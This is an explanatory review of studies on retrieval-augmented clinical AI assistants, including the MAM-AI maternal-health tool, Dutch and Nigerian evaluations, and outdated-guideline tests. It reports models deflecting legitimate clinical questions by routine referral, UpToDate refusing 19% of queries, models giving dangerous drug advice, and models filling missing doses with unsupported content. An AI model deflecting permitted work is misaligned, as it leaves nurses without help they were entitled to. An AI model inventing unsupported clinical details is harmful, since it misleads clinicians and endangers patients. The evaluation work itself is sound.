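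The Kenyan cases come from *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), in which panels of physicians rated answers without knowing who had written them. Ren used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check how many key facts from the reference answer appeared in each response and to flag responses that could harm a patient. Ren calls the share of key facts included "recall", but it measures completeness.

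HealthBench criteria can add or subtract points, so a model can score below zero. Ren chose the judge using physicians' existing labels for some HealthBench answers.

### Relevant passages for generated queries and for patient cases

No one had collected real searches of these guidelines, so a language model wrote the queries. As Ren (2026) explains in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, the model received one passage at a time and wrote a clinical question that the passage answers. A second, larger model then graded how useful each retrieved passage was:

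score = topic × (content + actionable guidance + density)

Topic is scored 0 or 1 and each of the other parts 0 to 2, so the score runs from 0 to 6. Density is the share of the passage that bears on the query. One query asked for alternative doses of iron and folic acid. A footnote that gave an exact substitute tablet scored 6. A passage with general dosing instructions and advice on storage and supplies scored 4, one on encouraging women to keep taking the tablets scored 2, and one on cost scored 0. Ren counts a passage as relevant if it scores at least 3, and as complete and specific if it scores at least 5.

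By this measure, 78% of the passages in EmbeddingGemma's top three were relevant, compared with 48% for Gecko, the embedding model that MAM-AI used earlier. EmbeddingGemma ranked third of seven search methods, behind two cloud models. It returned at least one complete and specific passage for 70% of queries, and the best method did so for 75%. Ren concludes that on-device retrieval is "essentially solved".

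The results on the Kenyan cases cast doubt on that conclusion. Only 40% of the passages EmbeddingGemma returned for them were relevant, and the average grade was 2.13 out of 6. Unlike the patient cases, the generated queries share wording with their source passages, which gives embedding search an advantage, as Ren acknowledges.

The collection is a smaller part of the problem. When Ren pooled the top 20 passages from all seven search methods, they included a relevant one for 96.5% of the Kenyan cases. But the pool could contain up to 140 passages per case, and the assistant's model receives three.

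### Better passages, the same answers

The next table shows the average share of key facts that MAM-AI's answers to the Kenyan cases covered, without retrieval and with passages retrieved using each embedding model.

| Prompt | No retrieval | Gecko | EmbeddingGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Deployed | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.279 |

Changing from Gecko to EmbeddingGemma raised the share of relevant passages from 27% to 40%, but the answers barely changed. The model did best with no passages under both prompts. Two runs of the same configuration differed by 0.013, so the gap of 0.049 between 0.328 and 0.279 is probably more than run-to-run variation. About 16% of answers were harmful, both with and without retrieval.

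Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than changing the search. Under the original prompt, Gemma 4 deflected on a third of the Kenyan cases, mostly by telling the nurse to refer the patient. The deployed prompt identifies the user as a clinician and instructs the model to give first-line treatment before any advice to refer. With this prompt, deflection fell to 3%, and the share of key facts covered with retrieval doubled.

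Ren also trained two rerankers on about 159,000 graded pairs of queries and passages. On the generated queries, they raised the share of relevant passages from 49% to between 72% and 79%, but the answers to the Kenyan cases did not improve. Ren treats this as further evidence that better retrieval does not improve the answers, but the evidence is weak because the rerankers did not improve retrieval on those cases, where the share of relevant passages stayed between 24% and 28%. Only the change of embedding model tested whether better passages led to better answers.

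Ren attributes the lack of improvement mainly to the small model's poor use of its passages, but also suggests that three passages may contain only part of a procedure and that guidelines may not answer some of the questions well. The evaluation could not separate these causes because Ren used oracle context to measure faithfulness and did not test whether ideal passages would help the model cover more key facts. Since 60% of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, poor retrieval could still explain much of the shortfall.

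A second team found almost no average effect in a similar assistant for Nigeria. Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested Gemma 4 E2B, a model about half the size of MAM-AI's. Their program ran a keyword search and accepted a passage only if it passed checks on topic, stage of pregnancy, timing and country. For 74 of 150 questions, at least one passage passed. The model answered those 74 questions with and without the passages, and a language model compared the answers:

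| Effect of the passages | Questions |
|---|---|
| Improved the answer | 11 |
| Left it about as good | 52 |
| Made it worse | 4 |
| Lower rating, cause unclear | 7 |

On a scale from 0 to 4, usefulness changed by an average of −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.15). One of the four answers that got worse was to a question about which maternal and newborn records to keep. The search returned advice on eating during pregnancy and breastfeeding, and the model answered about diet. The search drew on answers from earlier chatbot conversations that the team had checked against clinical sources, so the result is only indirect evidence about retrieval from guideline text.

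### The cost of retrieval in larger models

Ren ran larger models on the same questions, first without retrieval. The share of key facts covered rose from 0.27 for a 2-billion-parameter model to about 0.47 for models of 28 to 36 billion, but rose no further in models of up to 397 billion. Harmful answers fell from 26% at 2 billion parameters to between 6% and 9% at 26 to 33 billion. Storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a phone had almost no effect. MAM-AI's model covered 0.328 of the key facts with 4-bit weights and 0.320 with 16-bit weights.

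Adding retrieval lowered the HealthBench score by 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for the largest Gemma 4 model (33 billion parameters according to Ren, 31 billion according to Willison). The 0.01 drop is too small to interpret, but the 0.10 drop is substantial because the best models scored only about 0.27 without retrieval.

Ren's explanation is that a large model already knows most of what the passages contain, so they add little and can distract it. The mix of questions may also matter. In a HealthBench subset that Ren filtered by topic, nearly half of the physicians' labels concerned child health, while MAM-AI's collection focuses on pregnancy, birth and newborns. If many of the passages were off topic, they could have hurt a strong model more because its answers were better without them.

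### Two models of the same size

Ren compared Gemma 4 E4B with an older model of the same nominal size, Gemma 3n E4B, and used Qwen3.5-397B to show what a very large model could do. Ren tested each model with three prompts: the original, the deployed one, and a version of the deployed prompt that also set out the steps of a consultation. The Kenyan results in the table come from the whole assistant with retrieval, and the last column comes from the test with oracle context.

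| Model | Prompt | Key facts covered | Potentially harmful answers | Dangerous answers (of 312) | Unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Original | 0.139 | 12.8% | 0 | 2.64% |
| | Deployed | 0.279 | 15.7% | 1 | 3.31% |
| | With consultation steps | 0.338 | 17.0% | 0 | 3.55% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Original | 0.297 | 24.4% | 4 | 6.26% |
| | Deployed | 0.351 | 31.4% | 11 | 6.46% |
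| | With consultation steps | 0.389 | 28.8% | 15 | 6.72% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Original | 0.295 | 8.3% | 1 | 2.51% |
| | Deployed | 0.420 | 12.5% | 0 | 3.71% |
| | With consultation steps | 0.553 | 4.2% | 0 | 0.97% |

Gemma 3n covered more key facts than Gemma 4 under every prompt, but it gave nearly twice as many potentially harmful answers, and its answers were about twice as likely to be unfaithful. Choosing a model by completeness alone would have put the more dangerous one on the nurses' devices. Choosing by overall HealthBench score would have had the same result, because Gemma 3n scored higher there too.

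Under the original prompt, Gemma 4 gave no dangerous answers and had one of the lowest rates of unfaithful ones, but it covered only 14% of the key facts. This was largely because it so often just referred the patient, which counts as a faithful answer.

The deployed prompt reduced this behaviour but also slightly reduced faithfulness. With oracle context, Gemma 4's unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55 in 2,989 answers, while contradictions fell from 51 to 44. Most of Gemma 3n's excess errors relative to Gemma 4 were already present under the original prompt, when it contradicted the passages it was given in 91 answers and made unsupported additions in 96.

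In one of its dangerous answers, Gemma 3n recommended 250,000 units of benzathine penicillin for a woman with syphilis, about a tenth of the correct dose of 2.4 million units, which would leave the infection undertreated. In another, it suggested ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn with signs of sepsis. Ceftriaxone can displace bilirubin in such babies and lead to brain damage. Both answers named a specific drug, so a nurse could have acted on them.

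Ren had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, check the answers flagged as dangerous. For Gemma 3n, it confirmed all four under the original prompt, about 10 of 11 under the deployed prompt, and about 7 of 15 with the consultation steps. The confirmed counts therefore do not rise steadily as the flagged counts did. Gemma 4's single flagged answer turned out to be standard first aid for a choking child. In total, Gemma 3n gave about 21 confirmed dangerous answers and Gemma 4 gave none. The second model did not check the answers that the first judge had passed, so both models may have given other dangerous answers.

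Ren concludes that a model of this size cannot be both helpful and safe, but the table suggests a less strict trade-off. With the consultation steps, Gemma 4 covered more key facts than Gemma 3n did under the original prompt (0.338 against 0.297) and gave fewer potentially harmful answers (17.0% against 24.4%). Still, only the 397-billion-parameter model covered more than half of the key facts, and it was also the safest.

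### Unfaithful answers that the detector missed

The rates in the last column are minimums. Ren ran Lynx, a language model trained to detect hallucinations, on every answer. GPT-5 then reread the answers that Lynx rejected and set aside those that had only omitted something or declined to answer. GPT-5 did not check the answers that Lynx accepted, so the rates miss any unfaithful ones among them.

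To estimate how many unfaithful answers Lynx had missed, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 answers that Lynx had accepted for each combination of model and prompt. Extrapolating from that sample raised the rate of unfaithful answers for the deployed assistant's model from 3.3% to 23.1%, which implies that GPT-5 rejected about ten of the 50. The rate for Qwen3.5-397B with the consultation steps rose from 0.97% to 96.0%.

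Ren sets these higher figures aside because GPT-5 marked sound medical advice as unsupported whenever the three passages did not contain it, and long answers include more such advice. That is a good reason not to treat the 96% as a rate of medical error. But sound advice that the passages do not support is still unfaithful, so the deployed model's true rate of unfaithfulness is probably well above 3.3%. A sample of 50 answers is too small to estimate it precisely.

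The higher figures also weaken the comparison between the two small models. Ren writes that Gemma 3n remains worse under every prompt, but with the consultation steps the figures are 47.2% for Gemma 3n and 53.9% for Gemma 4. The case for choosing Gemma 4 therefore rests more on the errors that Lynx did catch and on the dangerous answers to the Kenyan cases.

Sixteen of the unfaithful answers resulted from contradictions in the document collection, where two passages in the prompt disagreed. A midwifery handbook advises repeating the dose of certain emergency contraceptive pills if a woman vomits within three hours, while WHO guidance sets the limit at two hours. Two WHO documents also disagree on whether active labour begins at 4 cm or 5 cm of cervical dilation. An answer that follows one passage contradicts the other, so the judge can mark it unfaithful either way. The 16 cases are too few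 to change the comparison between models.

### "Severe nausea" and "hyperemesis gravidarum"

Ren gave MAM-AI two queries about the same patient, a 20-year-old woman in the second trimester of her first pregnancy. The first said she was "suffering from severe nausea" and the second that she was "suffering from hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe, persistent vomiting in pregnancy. Both asked for the recommended treatment options.

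| | "Severe nausea" | "Hyperemesis gravidarum" |
|---|---|---|
| First passage | Textbook section on managing the condition, with named drugs and tests | General management section from another book, which mentions "an antiemetic" without naming one |
| Second passage | A guideline committee's reasons for its recommendations | Exercise telling students to find out what the condition is and how to treat it |
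| Third passage | Recommendations on reassurance and ginger | Definition of the condition, from the textbook that supplied the first passage for the other query |
| Drugs against vomiting in the answer | Promethazine, prochlorperazine, metoclopramide or a corticosteroid | "An antiemetic", and possibly prednisolone if she loses more than 5% of her weight |
| Tests in the answer | Urine, blood and ultrasound | None named |

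The collection contained the right section both times. The clinical term matched the passage that defines the condition and the exercise that repeats its name, but the textbook's treatment section ranked too low to be included, so the nurse who used the more precise term got the less useful answer.

The second answer followed its passages closely. It advised admission to hospital, intravenous fluids and vitamin supplements, as the first passage did, and repeated that passage's mention of an unnamed antiemetic almost word for word. A check against the passages would have found little wrong, though the answer cited the student exercise for advice on prednisolone that came from the first passage. The useful information was missing from the passages, so a faithful answer could not include it.

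MAM-AI's prompt allows the model to answer from medical knowledge when the passages are irrelevant. Here the passages were on topic, and the model did not add the drug names. Kim and colleagues similarly found that models dropped facts they knew when retrieved passages did not mention them. Ren did not run this query without retrieval, so it is unclear whether Gemma 4 would have named the drugs from memory.

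### Why a similarity threshold failed

If retrieval helps some answers and harms others, the program could use the passages only when the search seems to have worked. The simplest signal is the similarity between the question and each passage, which the search has already calculated. Below a set threshold, the model would answer from memory.

Ren measured how well similarity separates relevant from irrelevant passages by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen relevant passage has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On 6,228 passages retrieved for the Kenyan cases, the AUC was 0.72, below the 0.80 that Ren takes as the usual minimum for a workable threshold. A rule based on how far the best passage stood out from the others reached only 0.57.

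The next table shows the results at three thresholds. About 20% of the retrieved passages were complete and specific, meaning they scored at least 5 out of 6.

| Minimum similarity | Share of all passages kept | Share of kept passages that were complete and specific | Share of complete and specific passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 26% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 35% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 41% | 24% |

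At a similarity threshold of 0.50, the filter keeps nearly all the good passages, but three quarters of the passages it keeps are not good. At 0.60, it discards three quarters of the good passages, and most of what it keeps is still not good. For example, the student exercise on hyperemesis gravidarum covers the same subject as the treatment section, so the two are hard to separate by similarity score.

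Even a perfect measure of relevance might not show when to retrieve, because a relevant passage does not always improve the answer. In a test of Gemma 3n on 300 questions under the original prompt, Ren found that similarity predicted whether retrieval had helped or harmed an answer no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

Using retrieval only for the questions where it helped would have raised the share of key facts covered from 0.297 to 0.354. Some of that gain is probably due to chance, because a model's answers vary, and picking the better of two for each question raises the average even if retrieval has no real effect.

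Ren did not repeat the second test with Gemma 4 and the deployed prompt, so its result may not apply to the assistant as built. The first test does apply, because it compares similarity with relevance and involves no generated answers. Ren suggests looking for a signal in the model's own confidence or consistency instead, but has not built one.

### Judges without clinical training

Ren, the evaluation's only author, acknowledges lacking the clinical expertise to confirm which answers were dangerous. Language models wrote the search queries, graded the passages, counted the key facts and judged harm and faithfulness. The relevance judge agreed with a stronger model on whether a passage was relevant in 59 of 62 cases, and on whether it was complete and specific in 53 of 62. This agreement between models doesn't show that a midwife would have graded the passages the same way. Comparisons between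 configurations that the same judge scored are more reliable than the scores themselves.

Clinicians can also disagree. Three clinicians rated the 150 answers from Gemma 4 E2B in the Nigerian study, and 98% met the standard that Okenla and colleagues had set. But one clinician's ratings for completeness averaged 2.63 out of 4, while the other two gave 3.97. Agreement on safety was close to zero (an intraclass correlation of 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement).

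No nurse has used MAM-AI with patients in a study. Ren planned a study with nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, but a funding delay prevented it. The assistant also works only in English, although people there speak Swahili. Ren timed it on a single high-end tablet that is probably faster than the devices clinics would have.

A field test could follow the design in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). That trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities to work with or without help from a language model, and counted treatment failures within 14 days among 9,691 patients. A similar trial of MAM-AI would need a third group of nurses, using the same model without retrieval, to show whether retrieving guideline passages affects patient outcomes.

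## Knowledge the strongest models already hold

Retrieval hurt the largest model in Ren's tests more than the small one, and GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with conventional retrieval than any other model Kim and colleagues tested. Ren's explanation, that a large model has already learned most of what the passages contain, would fit both results. If it is right, a strong model should gain as much from retrieval as a weak one when the answer depends on a fact missing from both models' training data.

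### The knowledge boundary

The knowledge boundary separates facts a model can recall reliably from facts that were absent from its training data or too rare there for it to recall. Amlodipine's effect on blood pressure is well inside the boundary for any current model. A hospital's private antibiotic policy is outside it, and so is a recommendation revised after the model's training ended. A national rule may be on either side, depending on how much the training data contained about that country's guidelines.

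The formula from Pandey's study shows why the boundary between what a model knows and what it doesn't matters more as models improve. Suppose that retrieval corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong. A model that scores 60% from memory gains 9 points (0.40 × 30 − 0.60 × 5). A model that scores 90% loses 1.5 points (0.10 × 30 − 0.90 × 5), although it uses the passages equally well. On questions about the hospital's antibiotic policy, both models would start close to zero and gain nearly 30 points.

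### Invented drugs and diseases

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested this idea by giving the same models two kinds of fact. They retrieved from PrimeKG, a public knowledge graph that links drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats, instead of as passages of text.

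They searched the graph in two ways. In the simple method, a program found the entries most similar to the question and put the facts directly linked to them into the prompt. In the agentic method, GPT-4.1 identified the drugs and diseases in the question, wrote a database query, and retried up to twice if the query failed or returned nothing. Four models then answered between 150 and 200 questions from MedQA, the exam question set that Kim and colleagues also used.

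| Model | No retrieval | Simple method | Agentic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

No score changed by more than 3.4 points, and the confidence intervals extend 4 to 7 points either way, so none of the changes is distinguishable from zero. A pilot had suggested a pattern, with changes ranging from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 12.5, but it had only eight questions, so these were two questions gained and one lost. The pattern did not appear in the larger test.

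Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the graph's facts were redundant because the models had already learned them. This explanation fits GPT-5.2 but is less convincing for GPT-4.1-nano, which got 29% of the questions wrong and still gained almost nothing. The graph may not have contained the facts needed to answer those questions. Examination questions often ask which diagnosis fits a patient or what to do next, and links between drugs and diseases may not be enough to answer them. The agentic method's 82% success rate doesn't rule this out, because it counts queries that returned something, whether or not the result answered the question.

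For the second kind of fact, the researchers generated a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about them. Without the graph, the models scored between 21% and 23%, about the same as guessing. With the agentic method, they scored between 98.7% and 100%. Every model, from the weakest to the strongest, gained 75 to 79 points.

A third test put 24 textbook facts that the models reliably knew and 80 invented facts into one graph. All four models scored 100% on the textbook facts with and without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored between 22.5% and 32.5% without the graph and 100% with it.

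Invented facts isolate the effect of missing knowledge because no model can have seen them in training, so every model starts at chance and any gain must come from the graph. The mixed test also kept the search method, question format and answering model the same, so only the novelty of the fact could explain the difference.

Testing with invented facts also removes most of what makes guidelines difficult. Nothing in a model's training contradicts a retrieved fact about a fictional drug, but the model may have learned a revised guideline's old threshold from hundreds of documents. The graph also returned short, clean statements, with no outdated editions, passages for other patient groups or exceptions three paragraphs later. A simple lookup program without a language model also scored 100%, so these questions tested little beyond looking things up. The gain of 68 to 79 points is best read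 as an upper limit on what retrieval can add.

The effect does not depend on a graph. When the researchers wrote 40 invented facts into ordinary text and put the relevant passage directly into the prompt, accuracy rose from 20% to 100%. This matters for judging the study because both researchers list addresses at Samyama, whose database engine they used, and their main finding would hold equally well for a competitor's product or plain passages.

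They also tested real facts from after most of the models were trained, using 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026. The models had to match each drug to the condition it treats. Without retrieval, they answered correctly about 84% of the time, because drug names follow conventions. A name ending in "-penem" indicates a type of antibiotic, and one ending in "-trelvir" indicates an antiviral of the kind that treats COVID-19. The models did badly only on pivekimab sunirine, which treats a rare blood cancer. Its name doesn't indicate its use, and they matched it correctly once in 12 attempts.

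A model can therefore answer a question about a new fact if it can infer the answer. Doses and referral thresholds have no clues in their wording that would let a model infer them, so models would probably do worse on questions about those than on questions about what a new drug is for.

### General models against clinical products

In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose models with two existing retrieval products built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In the first version, they tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the version that *Nature Medicine* published on 12 June 2026, they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and added a new set of questions.

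The published study tested the systems on 500 MedQA questions, 500 prompts from HealthBench, and 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal GPT-based assistant during their work. HealthBench, which Ren also used, has marking criteria written by physicians. Twelve American clinicians, three per answer, rated the answers to the NYU Langone questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

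The table combines the benchmark scores in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* with the clinicians' average ratings from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies. Only the third test included Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above its search results.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
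|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | | | 3.27 |

The general models beat the clinical products on all three tests, but by very different margins. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. On HealthBench, the smallest gap between a general model and a clinical product was more than 14 points. On the real queries, the clinical products did no better than Google's free summary.

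The clinicians often disagreed about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, although most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. They agreed much more about the overall order, and all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical products.

The clinicians flagged hallucinations and harmful content separately from the scores, and neither varied significantly between the six systems. OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity (2.84). UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%, which may have lowered UpToDate's ratings. In optional notes on poor answers, the clinicians mentioned incomplete content 55 times and unsupported claims four times, so the gap between the products and the general models seems to be due more to omissions and presentation than to fabrication.

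### Objections from reviewers and companies

A journal reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had done all the grading in the study's first version, and that an OpenAI model had come first. In response, Vishwanath and colleagues added the real queries and the clinicians' ratings, and replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The study was testing these same three models, so the reviewer considered the problem only partly solved. The researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

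The same reviewer objected that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have been trained on the questions. This objection does not apply to the third test, because the real queries had never been public. However, clinicians had chosen to put those queries to a GPT model, so the test may be biased towards questions that suit such a model better than a reference tool.

The reviewer also wanted the answers matched for length or format, because the researchers had queried the clinical products by hand through their websites and the general models through APIs. The researchers declined, arguing that length and layout are part of what a clinician receives. A second reviewer mentioned NOHARM, a safety benchmark on which a specialised medical model narrowly beat the best general one. The researchers cite NOHARM in the published article as a reason for caution.

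Mandarapu and Kunkunuru raised a different problem when they tried to reproduce the benchmark scores. On the full HealthBench set, GPT-5.2 scored 46.5, and the benchmark's own model answers scored about 47. On HealthBench's Consensus subset, which has fewer criteria per question and no penalties, GPT-5.2 scored 90.9. They conclude that the published 88.0 must come from the Consensus subset. But in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers say they drew their questions at random from the full set. If Mandarapu and Kunkunuru are right, an 88 shows that GPT-5.2 met most of a short list of agreed criteria, which is much easier than giving a near-ideal answer. The ranking of the systems would not change as long as they were all scored the same way.

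The companies objected more strongly. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction and a public apology. The company said that the researchers had sought access to its system to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. It also criticised the use of public benchmarks that the general models could have seen in training. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers had published their scoring rubric and some sample questions, but not all 100 questions.

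Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. Spichak's article, dated 31 July 2026, mentions no correction or retraction, but it describes a later preprint in which OpenEvidence beat the general models. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the preprint's data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers, so the preprint's result needs at least as much caution as the one it contradicts.

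The MedQA ranking is already out of date. On 8 September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's new Darwin model had scored 100%.

### Why the gap does not measure retrieval

The study compares finished clinical products that retrieve medical sources with general models that had search tools switched on. No system answered the same questions with and without search, so the study cannot test the effect of retrieval.

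The gap could also come from the underlying language models. Neither company discloses which model its product uses, and a weaker model would give worse answers whatever the search returned. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say why the products did worse. Timing may also have contributed, because they collected some of the products' answers to MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025 but ran the general models in February 2026.

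To measure the effect of retrieval, researchers would have to run OpenEvidence's model on the same questions with search switched off, as Vollmer and colleagues did with their five models. Only the company could do this, because outsiders can't switch off the product's search. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a retrieval product built for medicine did not give doctors better answers than a strong general model with web search.

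The examination questions also mostly covered material the models had already learned, and the clinicians' everyday queries probably did too. The researchers suggest that hospitals should develop models that use their own data, which a general model could not have learned.

### Recommendations that have changed

Revised guidelines are the most common real example of knowledge a model may lack. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from successive editions of guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

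Without retrieval, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. The figures were 71.1% and 16.9% for GPT-4.1, and 54.9% and 25.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. So even the strong models chose the outdated recommendation on about one question in six.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text because fewer later documents have cited it. So a model may have seen a guideline published a year before its cutoff but recall it less reliably than one from ten years earlier.

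Models are also poor at judging when the guidance they recall was in force. The researchers took guidelines with exactly two editions and asked whether the old and new statements were in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers switched at the right year in 3.6% of cases. A model that has learned both versions of a threshold may therefore be unable to tell reliably which one replaced the other.

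Guan and colleagues then gave the models search tools through two existing agent systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni.

| Model | No tools | ToolUniverse | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

Only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse improved clearly, by 5.6 points. The scores without tools are higher here than in the main test. They match the earlier figures when invalid and "I don't know" answers are left out, so this comparison probably covers only the questions a model attempted.

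These gains are far below the 15 points that Bergamaschi and colleagues measured with the correct revised edition already in the prompt, and closer to what web search added in their study. Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the model found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that disagreed with it, and the answer was wrong. For a strong model, the difficulty with revised guidance seems to be mostly in getting the current edition without also retrieving other editions.

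Giving a model the current text does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of real guidelines, such as a new dose, a wider patient group or a weaker recommendation. They gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and asked for the updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, incorporated it fully and was clinically correct.

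| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, left something out or got something wrong in more than a fifth of its answers, even with the new evidence in its prompt. With invented facts, every model scored close to 100% once it had the fact, because the fact was a single link. A revised recommendation has a strength, a population and conditions, so a model can get the main point right and miss one of these.

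Two clinicians checked 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a sample partly chosen to include more of certain kinds of guideline change. They judged 144 answers incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically wrong. They were slightly stricter than GPT-5, accepting 52.0% of the answers as fully updated compared with its 57.3%. GPT-5 had also extracted and verified the guideline changes, so any misreading could affect both the questions and the grading. GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers and found almost the same gap between recognising a change and incorporating it (31.4 points against 32.3).

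### When memory and passage disagree

Suppose a model learned from many documents that treatment for postpartum haemorrhage starts at 500 mL, and the search returns the newer recommendation to act at 300 mL if the woman has abnormal vital signs. The model can follow the passage, answer from memory, or blend the two, for example by giving the 300 mL threshold without the condition about vital signs. A model that learned the newer recommendation may also receive a passage from the old edition.

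Zeng and colleagues found that 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept the old recommendation and, by another measure, 4.5% mixed old and new advice. The old advice persisted most often when the new guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) or widened the patient group it covers (10.6%), and least often when the guideline had added something new (3.0%). A model can get the drug right but miss a change in the strength of the recommendation or in the patients it covers.

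This is weaker evidence than it seems that models keep to what they learned in training, because the prompt contained both the old recommendation and the new evidence. A model that gave the old advice may have copied it from the prompt. The experiment is closer to a search that returns two editions of the same guideline than to a model relying on what it learned.

When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence, outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. Most of the incomplete answers had other faults, such as a missing condition, the wrong strength or the wrong population, and telling the model which source to prefer does not supply a missing condition.

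The Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested gave up some correct answers from memory to follow a superseded edition, which is clearer evidence of whether memory or the retrieved passage determines the answer. Outdated passages were more dangerous for those models than outdated memories. None of these experiments directly measured how often a model rejects a newer recommendation because it remembers an older one, which would require testing its memory on each question before showing it the new passage.

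Training a model on the new guideline instead of retrieving it leads to similar errors. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a revision to liver cancer screening that changed who counts as high-risk but not the next step for patients with a clear ultrasound and a normal blood marker. A model can fail to learn the new definition or wrongly change its answer about the next step. The proposed remedy is to train on groups of related cases, some affected by the revision and some not, so that the model learns which cases the revision affects.

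### Dutch general practice

A model may also know international advice well but national guidelines poorly. *Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare* (Apawti, 2026) tested retrieval on the guidelines of the Dutch College of General Practitioners (NHG). A model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series answered about 195 factual questions and about 195 patient cases, each with five retrieved passages, and a language model checked the answers for several kinds of error.

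| | Factual questions | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|
| No error detected | 70.6% | 38.5% |
| Search missed needed information | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| Answer contained substantial unsupported content | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| Answer misinterpreted the passages | 10.3% | 14.4% |

The drop from factual questions to patient cases matches what Masanneck and colleagues found with neurology guidelines. Apawti's explanation is similar. Patient cases describe symptoms, while the guidelines are organised by diagnosis and treatment, so the wording of the question is a poor guide to the right passage.

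Apawti counted an answer as containing fabricated content if the passages supported fewer than 80% of its claims. By this measure, 38 of the 61 answers (62%) to patient cases where the search had missed something contained fabricated content, compared with about 15% of answers to the other cases. For factual questions, the rates were 63% and about 9%, respectively. When the passages lacked a detail such as a dose, the model supplied one from memory instead of saying that the information was missing.

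Some of that content may have been correct, since the check compared it only with the passages. But a detail recalled from general medical text is most likely to be wrong where Dutch practice differs from practice elsewhere, which is also where a Dutch doctor most needs the guideline. A strong model's wide knowledge is both useful and risky here, because it lets the model complete almost any answer fluently without the local rule.

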